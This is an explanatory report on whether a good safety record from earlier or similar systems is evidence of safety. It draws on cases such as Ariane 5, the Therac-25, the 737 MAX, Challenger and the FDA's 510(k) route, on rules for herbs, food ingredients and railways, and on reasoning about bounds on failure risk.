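The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996, and broke up about half a minute after liftoff. Its guidance unit, which measured the rocket's angle and speed, was almost the same as the one that had worked well on Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault was in a program that aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this program kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could restart without a delay of 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because people thought it unwise to change software that worked.

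The program converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The number never got that large in the first 40 seconds of Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. When the number no longer fit, the guidance computer shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit couldn't take over because it ran the same software and had shut down the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

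More Ariane 4 flights wouldn't have revealed the fault, because Ariane 4 never flew the path that triggered it. Engineers had checked the software for this kind of error and found seven variables at risk, but they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal speed, one of the three, on Ariane 4. Nobody checked whether it was also true on Ariane 5, because the project's partners had agreed to leave the new flight path out of the unit's specification.

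Confidence in the old unit probably also led the project to drop a test that could have caught the fault. Planners had intended to include the real guidance units in ground simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The inquiry board accepted the technical reasons for this decision but saw a definite risk in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation. After the accident, investigators ran the software on the ground with Ariane 5's actual flight path and reproduced the failure.

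### A bug that only blew fuses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated tumors with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Its maker, AECL, adapted the software from the older Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20, as Leveson and Turner explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if something was wrong. AECL left some of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

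One bug in the Therac-25 appeared when an operator entered a treatment and then changed its type within about eight seconds. The screen showed the correction, but part of the machine kept the old settings. The Therac-20 had the same bug. At a Chicago training center, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week when new students used it, then not at all for months. The center's physicist, Frank Borger, traced this to the bug only after the Therac-25 accidents.

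The Therac-20 therefore had a clean record of accidents but not of failures. Its software would have looked safe to anyone who counted only injured patients, but investigating the blown fuses might have revealed the bug. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, not of the software itself. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson (2017) still found overconfidence in reused software "rampant".

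The Therac-25's own early record was misleading too. Hospitals had used the machines since 1983, apparently without incident, but this fault occurred only when operators typed quickly, and operators type faster with practice. A hospital physicist in Tyler, Texas, had to practice before he could reproduce the overdose at will, and AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce it until he learned that speed mattered. The risk may well have grown as staff gained experience, so two years without a known incident were poor evidence that the machine would be safe in the third.

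AECL, which made the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, was in the best position to know about its accidents. In February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred, although it had already investigated an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, and a patient in Georgia had sued it. Its 1983 safety analysis had put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. That analysis left out programming errors because AECL reasoned that extensive testing had reduced them.

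### A new function in an old airliner

Boeing's 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airliner that American regulators first certified in 1967. It entered service in May 2017 and flew for 17 months without a fatal crash. Then one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In September 2018, a defender of the MAX could have cited half a century of 737s and more than a year without a fatal crash as evidence that it was safe.

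The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which affected its handling. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), this led to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. The similarity that made the earlier planes' record seem relevant therefore depended partly on MCAS, which was new to the 737. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

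When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, American rules require a new assessment only of the changed areas and whatever the changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from nine countries and the European Union, found that this process had been followed and worked for separate changes, but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects or how systems interacted. During development, engineers also modified MCAS, a flight control function originally designed for tight turns at high speed, to work at low speeds, which made a fairly benign system much more aggressive. Anyone who still relied on judgments about the early version was inferring the new version's safety from its predecessor's, as people do with whole aircraft.

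Boeing's engineers knew how MCAS had changed because they made the changes. The FAA was not adequately aware of what the system did, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) adds that Boeing withheld key information from regulators and pilots.

There was also a warning the day before the first crash, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). On the same aircraft's previous flight, the same sensor gave MCAS false readings. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log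 but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know about that fix.

### Damage read as margin

The space shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew when Challenger took off on January 28, 1986. A joint in one of its booster rockets failed, and all seven people on board died. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded or leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed these joints. NASA had accepted this damage partly because those flights came back safely.

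On one shuttle flight, an O-ring eroded to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report, replied that engineers had not designed the rings to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam when a new bridge carries its expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The erosion also varied between flights and joints for reasons nobody understood, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

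Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000 from managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Opinions about the reliability of the main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight, differed just as much.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
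|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own estimate of the risk from the engines' record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the risk is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting problems that engineers knew about but hadn't solved.

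The 24 successful missions gave little reason to prefer one estimate over the other. Such a run had a 79% chance if the true risk was 1 in 100 per mission and nearly a 100% chance if it was 1 in 100,000, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The record of solid-fuel rockets was more informative. A range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 flights, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials dismissed the comparison because those rockets carried no crew. The shuttle retired in 2011 after two losses in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers and the safety officer had chosen a much better reference class.

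NASA also relaxed its definition of failure. The FAA treats a cracked turbine blade as a failure, which leaves a margin before the blade breaks. Blades in the shuttle's fuel pumps kept cracking, and NASA eventually counted only a broken blade as a failure, so by its definition no engine had ever failed. NASA let the blades run for up to 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found cracks in some at that point.

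The shuttle's record also contained a warning about cold weather. The presidential commission found O-ring damage on only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every colder launch. It was 36°F when Challenger took off. The evening before, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had argued against launching in the cold, but the discussion focused on flights with damage. The pattern is much easier to see when the undamaged flights are included, because all of them launched at 61°F or above.

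### Getting used to warnings

Feynman suggested that NASA's managers either exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect their funding or sincerely believed in it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that they were sincere. In her account, engineers found unexpected damage to the rings, analyzed it, judged the risk acceptable and recorded that judgment, all according to NASA's rules. The next damaged ring then had to look worse than the accepted ones to cause alarm. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In 2003, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

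If Vaughan is right, checking whether people are honest won't protect an outside assessor. Careful analyses by people who believe them are harder to discount than the word of a manager who has a reason to mislead. The assessor would have to compare the latest judgment with the original design requirements instead of with the previous judgment.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people respond to luck in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants judged a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but some participants read that the mission succeeded, some that only luck kept a flaw from ruining it, and some that the flaw did ruin it. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and better than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants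 decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Everyone received the same estimate of the danger, but those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive.

The rover drivers' choice is easier to defend than the ratings of the manager. If engineers put the chance of damage at 40% per storm, a rover would have only about a 22% chance of getting through three storms unharmed. Getting through all three is therefore some evidence that the estimate was too high. A shuttle that returns with burned seals is a different kind of near miss, because the burning is itself evidence about the risk.

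The same shuttle flight can be strong evidence that a joint is bad or very slight evidence that it is sound, depending on whether people record the damage. To use made-up numbers, suppose a sound joint suffers damage on 1% of flights, and 1% of damaged joints fail completely. A bad joint suffers damage on 30% of flights, and 10% of those joints fail. The probability of returning safely with damage is then 0.99% with a sound joint and 27% with a bad one, so such a flight is 27 to 1 evidence that the joint is bad. If people record only that the shuttle returned safely, the probabilities are 99.99% and 97%, which very slightly favors a sound joint.

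### Stretching a successful design

Bridge designers have gone wrong without any such warnings, by extending designs that had worked. In 1977 P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker examined famous failures including the Dee Bridge (1847), the Tay Bridge (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907) and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge (1940). They found that an effect too small to matter in early examples of a design became decisive as engineers made later ones longer or lighter. The accepted methods that the designers followed did not account for this effect.

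The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened. Its main span was 2,800 feet long and its stiffening girders were 8 feet deep, a ratio of 350 to 1. New York's Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, which had opened a year earlier, had a 2,300-foot span and 11-foot girders, a ratio of about 209 to 1. The Tacoma deck was strong enough for the traffic but so light and flexible that a moderate gale twisted it apart. The success of earlier suspension bridges was good evidence that the new bridge could carry its load, but much weaker evidence of how its slimmer deck would behave in wind.

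The engineer Henry Petroski argued that long success encourages this, because designers become bolder and forget why their predecessors were cautious. He also drew on Sibly and Walker's observation that major bridge failures came about 30 years apart, roughly one professional generation, and suggested that another was due around 2000. London's Millennium Bridge swayed alarmingly when it opened in 2000, but it didn't collapse. The 30-year pattern rests on about five bridges picked from a much longer list of failures, so it could easily be a coincidence. The account of how small effects grow with scale doesn't depend on that pattern.

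### What famous failures leave out

All of these cases are famous because something failed, while a derivative airliner that flies safely for thirty years draws no inquiry. A collection of failures can therefore make good records look worthless even when they are very informative. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 new systems have predecessors with good records and 1% of these fail, while the other 100 have no such predecessors and 10% fail. Nine of the 19 failures would then involve systems whose predecessors had good records, even though such systems failed only a tenth as often as the others.

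| | Systems | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessors with good records | 900 | 9 |
| No such predecessors | 100 | 10 |

In this example, a good record cuts the risk of failure tenfold, though nine systems with good records still failed. An author could fill a book with those nine, but we also need to look at the 900 to learn how much a good record lowers the risk.

Comparing cases can show why a system failed. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared a bug, but only the Therac-25, which lacked the older machine's hardware protection, overdosed patients. Investigators reproduced Ariane 5's failure by running software reused from Ariane 4 with the new rocket's flight path. These comparisons are good evidence of what went wrong, and they give assessors specific things to look for in other systems. They also disprove the claim that a proven component is always safe in a new system, but they don't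 show how often such a component turns out to be unsafe.

Aviation is the obvious place to look for a failure rate, since it has many derivative designs and detailed accident statistics. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, but that figure combines derivatives and wholly new designs. The evidence from individual aircraft types is mixed.

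| Airliner and year it entered service | Design | Early record |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320, 1988 | New | Three fatal crashes in under four years |
| Boeing 777, 1995 | New | No passenger killed in a crash for 18 years |
| Boeing 737 Next Generation, 1998 | Derivative | Nobody on board killed in a crash for over eight years |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2017 | Derivative | Two fatal crashes in under two years |

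These four are hand-picked too, and another four might suggest a difference. A fair comparison would include every type, count flights instead of years, and match aircraft from the same period. Flying has become much safer over the decades, and a derivative always enters service later than the original, so derivatives would look safer even if reusing a design had no effect on safety.

Feynman does give failure rates, and they were lower with more experience. He estimated that mature solid rockets failed about half as often as solid rockets overall. The shuttle's engines had 13 serious failures in the first half of their running time and 3 in the second. In both cases engineers had found and fixed faults, so time in service wasn't the only thing that changed.

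Lessons from famous successes need as much caution as lessons from famous failures. Leveson praises SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, which began after the Thresher sank in 1963. Before then, the navy had been losing a submarine about every three years. At that rate it would have lost 18 in the next 54 years, but it lost none that SUBSAFE had certified. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not been certified. Luck can hardly explain the difference, but other improvements in submarines may account for some of it. SUBSAFE bases its decisions on verifiable facts, such as measurements and test results, and doesn't accept predicted probabilities of failure.

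Feynman found similar discipline in the team that wrote the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a hostile customer would, and it had found only about six unexpected errors in the program's history. Some managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the program. Feynman opposed this because even a small change to one part of the software could cause errors in another. The managers were using the good record as a reason to cut the tests that had helped produce it, much as AECL had removed the interlocks.

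## How have laws that accept past use as proof of safety worked?

AECL and NASA decided for themselves how much weight to give a good record. In some fields, legislators have decided this in advance by letting companies rely on past use instead of doing new studies.

| Rule | What the company must show | Who checks | What defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 510(k) route for medical devices | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market | The FDA, before sale | A new use, new safety questions, or an older device that the FDA took off the market |
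| EU traditional herbal medicines | 30 years of medicinal use, normally including 15 in the EU | National medicines agencies, before sale | Signs of harm in normal use, or poor evidence of the past use |
| EU traditional foods from other countries | 25 years in the customary diet of many people in at least one non-EU country | EU governments and the European Food Safety Authority, before sale | A reasoned safety objection within four months |
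| US food ingredients "generally recognized as safe" | Common use in food before 1958 that experts accept as showing safety | The company and its experts | A different use, or new evidence of harm |
| EU railway reference systems | A similar system has proved safe in use and would still qualify for approval | An independent assessment body | A difference that the company cannot show to be as safe |

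### Substantial equivalence

Before 1976 the FDA generally didn't review medical devices before they went on sale. That year Congress sorted devices into three classes by risk. The riskiest, such as implantable defibrillators, normally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices, such as diagnostic catheters, take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, 98% of the devices that need review before sale reach the market this way.

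The definition in the U.S. Code (2010) requires the new device to have the same intended use as the predicate, which the FDA judges from the label the maker proposes. A device that also uses the same technology meets the definition. If the materials, design or energy source differ significantly, the maker must show that the device is as safe and effective as one on the market and that it raises no "different questions of safety and effectiveness". The FDA may request only the information it needs for this comparison, and must consider the least burdensome way for the maker to provide it.

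Equivalence to a predicate is evidence of safety only if the predicate is itself safe. The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, to review the 510(k) route. The institute's report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), explains that nobody had assessed the safety of individual devices already on sale in 1976. Expert panels had only sorted types of device into classes. Since 1990, the law has also let makers use newer 510(k) devices as predicates, so a device can be cleared through a chain of comparisons that leads back to one nobody assessed. The report concluded that clearance was not a finding of safety and recommended replacing the route. O'Reilly (2019), in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*, writes that he and the others who drafted the 1976 law had intended substantial equivalence as a temporary measure.

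The FDA rarely rejects a device for being too different. About 15% of the moderate- and high-risk 510(k) applications it decided between 2005 and 2007 involved new technology, and the Institute of Medicine reports that the agency found 99.5% of these devices substantially equivalent. Because nearly all of them pass, clearance is weak evidence that a device is safe. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 such devices are safe enough and 50 are not. If the FDA rejects five, all of them unsafe, then 950 of the remaining 995 are safe enough, so clearance raises the chance that a device is safe enough from 95% to about 95.5%. The real effect is probably larger, because makers who expect a rejection may improve the device or never apply.

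### A hip with 95 ancestors

In August 2010 DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants worldwide. The implants had a metal ball that turned in a metal socket, and the rubbing could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. In British registry data, about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years, several times the usual rate.

The FDA had cleared the American version, the ASR XL, through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the chain of earlier devices behind that clearance back more than five decades and found 95 different devices. The early ones included metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed.

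A long chain of comparisons can hide a large change. If a device has 20 successors and each fails 5% more often than the one before, no single comparison looks alarming, and a study of ordinary size would miss the difference. The last successor still fails about 2.7 times as often as the original device. Comparing each new device with one fixed standard would prevent this drift, as comparing O-ring damage with the original design requirements would have at NASA.

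Makers can also cite several predicates at once, so each part of a device can have a precedent even when the combination has none. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) reports that devices with multiple predicates were more likely to be recalled. In 2016 the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal hip implants.

### What the recalls show

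Critics of the 510(k) route often cite a 2011 study by Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen. They examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had put in Class I, its category for the most dangerous faults. Of these, 80 involved 510(k) devices and 21 involved devices with premarket approval, but far more devices take the 510(k) route. If Shapiro's 98% also held for those years, devices with premarket approval were about 13 times as likely to have a Class I recall. That wouldn't show that premarket approval makes devices more dangerous, because a fault in a defibrillator is much more likely to kill someone than a fault in most 510(k) devices.

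Comparing similar devices within the 510(k) route is more informative. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Kadakia and colleagues could identify the predicates of 127, and 56 of these devices (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Interpreting that share requires knowing how common recalled predicates are among devices that caused no trouble, so the study also compared devices whose predicates had Class I recalls with matched devices whose predicates did not. The first group was 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

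Another 2023 study, by Alexander Everhart and colleagues, covered a wider range of devices. According to MedTech Dive, a new device was 81% more likely than average to be recalled if its maker cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Devices with older predicates had fewer recalls, as we would expect if long use exposes faults, although older predicates may also just be simpler.

Neither study was an experiment, so careless makers, rather than bad designs, may explain the pattern. Either way, a recalled predicate is a warning sign for anyone deciding whether to clear a new device, but the law mostly lets makers ignore it. A predicate becomes unusable only if the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds it misbranded or adulterated, so one that its maker recalled can still qualify. Joseph Ross, one of Kadakia's coauthors, told Medical Xpress (2023) that closing this loophole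 would take an act of Congress.

### AI as a small difference

The FDA has authorized more than one thousand AI-enabled medical devices, nearly all through the 510(k) route. Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 of them in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Makers had recalled 60 of the 950, in 182 recall events, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation on record.

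The 60 recalled devices are about 6% of the 950, a lower share than for 510(k) devices in general, but many of the 950 were too new to have had much chance of a recall. Their newness also inflates the 43% share of recalls that came early, since a device on sale for only a year can only have early recalls. The lack of clinical validation is more worrying, because it leaves the predicate as the main evidence, and the predicate may contain no AI at all.

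In February 2026 Reuters reported on TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. The reports are unconfirmed, and the company that now owns TruDi disputes that they show the AI hurt anyone. Nobody can calculate rates from the reports without the number of operations in each period. But TruDi's record from its first three years was not evidence about faults in the AI software added later.

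### The case for the 510(k) route

Studies of devices cleared in the 2000s and 2010s suggest that makers eventually recall only about one in ten, usually for faults less serious than Class I. Despite its criticisms, the Institute of Medicine's committee saw no public-health crisis. It thought the continued use of the pre-1976 devices justified at least some confidence in them, but it also found the data on harm too poor to support strong conclusions either way. A low recall rate is also ambiguous, because a fault that nobody notices doesn't lead to a recall.

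Clinical trials would be expensive and would often miss rare faults. By the rule of three, a trial needs 3,000 patients without a serious failure to show that such failures affect fewer than one in 1,000, and many devices have too few users for that. Even with premarket approval, regulators can't tell which devices will go wrong. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that when Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices that had gone through this process, most features of the devices and their trials did not predict recalls.

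Trials can also lead to deaths by delaying a good device. In a hypothetical example, a new heart pump has a 95% chance of saving 500 lives a year and a 5% chance of killing 1,000 a year. Waiting three years for a trial would lead to about 1,425 deaths on average and prevent about 150. If the pump were only slightly better than the old one and would save ten lives a year, waiting would lead to about 29 deaths and still prevent 150. This limits the argument for skipping trials of 510(k) devices, since patients usually lose little by waiting for a device nearly the same as one they already have. However, a small change is also less likely to do serious harm.

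The best compromise may be to clear devices quickly and then monitor them closely. A hip registry records which implant each patient received and whether it was later removed. Data from such a registry revealed the problem with the ASR hips without a trial. But the American College of Cardiology's summary *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (2024) reports that, among the recalled heart devices in one study, no 510(k) device had been under formal surveillance after it went on sale.

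### Thirty years of herbs

The European Union lets companies register traditional herbal medicines without new clinical trials. Under a 2004 directive, the company must document at least 30 years of medicinal use and supply a review of the published safety data with an expert's report. The product must be suitable for use without a doctor's supervision, at a specified strength and dose. National regulators can ask for more data, and they can refuse a product that might be harmful in normal use, no matter how long people have used it.

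For traditional foods from outside the EU, a 2015 regulation requires both 25 years of use and data on the food's composition. The EU authorized fonio, a West African grain, under this rule in 2018. If an EU government or the European Food Safety Authority raises a reasoned safety objection, the company seeking approval has to submit a fuller application that answers it.

Counting the years a product has been used doesn't measure how carefully anyone looked for harm. For example, healers in Europe and Asia used birthworts, plants that contain a poison called aristolochic acid, for centuries. In the early 1990s, doctors in Brussels found kidney failure in women who had taken slimming pills at the same clinic. A Chinese birthwort had replaced another herb in the pills, and more than a hundred patients eventually developed kidney disease. Nortier and colleagues (2000) examined the kidneys and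 ureters that surgeons had removed from 39 of them and found cancer in 18.

Healers could easily have missed this. If a herb doubles the risk of a kidney disease that one person in 100 gets anyway, a healer who gives it to 500 people over 30 years will see about ten cases instead of five, most of them long after treatment. If the herb instead gave one patient in 50 a rash within an hour, the healer would also see ten cases but would soon recognize the cause. The harm in Brussels came to light because one clinic had treated many fairly young women, in whom kidney failure is rare.

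By 1981, laboratory tests had already shown that aristolochic acid caused tumors in rats within months, and Germany withdrew medicines containing it that year. The preamble to the EU's herbal directive acknowledges that a long tradition of use doesn't rule out safety concerns, and the EU's herbal committee notes in its assessments when a herb lacks adequate tests for genetic damage.

### Generally recognized as safe

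Since 1958, American companies have needed FDA approval for food additives, but not for substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe, or "GRAS". Under the regulation in the eCFR (the official online collection of federal rules), this recognition can rest on either scientific evidence as strong as an additive would need or common use in food before 1958, which requires less scientific evidence. FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* defines common use as substantial consumption by a significant number of people. If the food was eaten mainly abroad, a second, independent source must confirm its history of use.

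Past use counts as proof of safety only if it matches the new use. Nutritional Outlook points out that modern methods can isolate a substance in purer form and much larger amounts than anyone ate before 1958. A history of people eating a plant doesn't prove that a concentrated extract is safe at a higher dose. New information can also reopen the question of safety at any time.

The FDA sometimes takes decades to decide that an ingredient is not "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). Partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, entered American kitchens in the early twentieth century, and companies long treated them as GRAS. In 2015 the FDA decided that they no longer qualified, because trans fat causes heart disease. A federal estimate found that removing them could prevent up to 7,000 deaths a year. Heart disease is so common that nobody could have traced a particular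 heart attack to margarine. Researchers found the link by measuring how trans fat affects cholesterol and by following large groups of people for years.

The current dispute in the United States is mostly about who decides whether an ingredient is safe. The FDA decides for additives, but Food Safety Magazine explains that experts outside government can decide for ingredients "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), and the company doesn't have to tell the FDA. According to Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory*, at least 1,000 substances had entered American food this way by 2011. Semuels (2026), in *The Trump Administration Wants More Food Ingredient Disclosure*, quotes health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as saying that the FDA could tell him only that the food supply contained between 4,000 and 12,000 ingredients. If officials don't know that people are eating an ingredient,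 they are unlikely to connect it with an illness, so years without reported harm are very weak evidence that it is safe.

In August 2026 the FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it of ingredients they consider "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* describes this as a reversal, since the FDA had long held that handling mandatory notices would take too many resources. The agency cites products such as tara flour, a seed protein that was already on the market when the FDA learned of it. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen meal that contained tara flour.

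Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) explains that the proposal would still let companies sell an ingredient while the FDA reviews the notice, because the agency lacks the authority to require approval first. Failing to notify would not by itself make a food illegal, but it would make the ingredient a higher priority for review. For ingredients already on sale, companies could submit a short form without safety data. Natural foods that Americans widely ate before 1958 would stay exempt if they have had only conventional processing and present no known hazard.

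Comments are open until December 9, 2026, and companies would have 18 months to comply once a final rule took effect. Some legislators want to go further. JD Supra's *Reforming GRAS* describes a Senate bill that would treat unlisted GRAS substances as adulterated. New York's legislature has passed a bill requiring notice to the state, but the governor had not signed it as of August, according to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes To Modify Self-Certification Rules For "Safe" Food Ingredients*.

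### Hazard by hazard on the railways

A 2013 EU railway regulation applies when a company makes a significant change to a railway. The company lists the hazards and can deal with each one by following an accepted code of practice, estimating the risk directly, or comparing the new system with a reference system. The reference system must have similar functions, connections to other equipment, and operating and environmental conditions. It must also have proved acceptably safe in use, as with the proven-in-use standards for components.

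As with the imaginary M200 airliner, the comparison covers only the hazards that both systems share. A good record for automatic doors on one line can't show that passengers on another line won't fall into the wide gap beside its curved platforms. For that hazard, the company would have to find a reference system with such platforms or use one of the other two methods.

As written, this is the most careful of the five rules, but its results are hard to measure because serious train accidents are rare in Europe and the railways follow many other safety rules.

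### What separates the better rules

The railway rule would have prevented some of the worst mistakes made under the 510(k) route. Under that rule, a reference system has to be good enough for approval today. The abandoned metal hips at the start of the ASR's chain of predicates would probably have failed that test, as would many of the recalled predicates in Kadakia's study. A 510(k) predicate only has to be legally on the market, and the maker need not show how many patients used it or how they fared. The route seems to have worked when a predicate happened to have a good record and the change was small, but the law guarantees neither condition.

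An outside check before sale also matters. Any EU government can block a traditional food from the short route by raising a reasoned objection, whereas an American company can decide that its own ingredient is safe without telling anyone. The FDA's proposal would reduce this difference but not eliminate it.

However, trans fat would have passed even the railway's conditions in 1950. People had eaten it for decades, in the same foods and similar amounts, with no known harm. A derailment is obvious on the day it happens, so a railway's record can show that derailments are rare. Past use is much weaker evidence about harms that appear slowly, look like common illnesses or have no obvious connection to the product. For those harms, a rule also needs a test that could detect them. For herbs, this could simply be a laboratory test for genetic damage, required along with the 30 years of use. Such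 a test would cost far less than a clinical trial.

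## How often have safety claims for new systems been wrong?

So far we have looked at how often earlier technologies failed, such as how often cars crashed or implants broke down. We can also look at past safety claims. For example, regulators certified the 737 MAX as safe, and NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. When we hear a new claim of this kind, we can ask how often similar claims, backed by similar evidence, turned out to be false.

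### A ceiling on the risk

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a formula that uses how often such claims have been wrong. Suppose a maker claims that its system fails at most once in a billion uses, and an assessor is 99% confident in this. If the claim is false, the assessor doesn't know how often the system fails, but is sure that it fails no more than once in 1,000 uses.

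Imagine 100 systems that fit this description. In 99 of them the failure probability is at most one in a billion, and in the other it is at most one in 1,000. If we pick one of the 100 at random and use it once, the chance of a failure is at most

0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/100,000

In general, the risk on the next use is at most *p* × *q*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *q*<sub>H</sub>, where *p* is the confidence in the claim, *q*<sub>L</sub> is the claimed rate, and *q*<sub>H</sub> is the worst plausible rate if the claim is false. In the example, this upper limit is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the one bad system.

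Claiming a lower failure rate does little to lower the ceiling on the chance of failure. If the maker does more analysis and now claims one failure in a trillion uses, and the assessor is still 99% confident, the ceiling falls by about one part in 10,000. It would fall tenfold if the assessor became 99.9% confident in the original claim, or if engineers showed that the system fails at most once in 10,000 uses even if the claim is false. The stronger claim may also deserve less confidence, which would raise the ceiling.

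Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend fallback claims. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that, if the one-in-a-billion claim is false, the system still fails at most once in a million uses, perhaps because a separate device shuts it down. Although this fallback claim is much weaker than the original, it does far more to limit the risk, lowering the ceiling from one in 100,000 to about one in a million.

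### How accident-free use lowers the ceiling

Use without accidents gradually rules out the highest failure rates. In another example from the same paper, an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. The assessor needs to see about 1,000 uses without an accident before believing that the risk on the next use is at most one in 10,000. The table extends the example, using conservative Bayesian inference and assuming nothing about how often the system fails if the claim is false.

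| Uses without an accident | Highest risk on the next use | Failure probability of a bad system that gives this risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1 |
| 10 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 90 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,600 | 1 in 900 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 8,400 |

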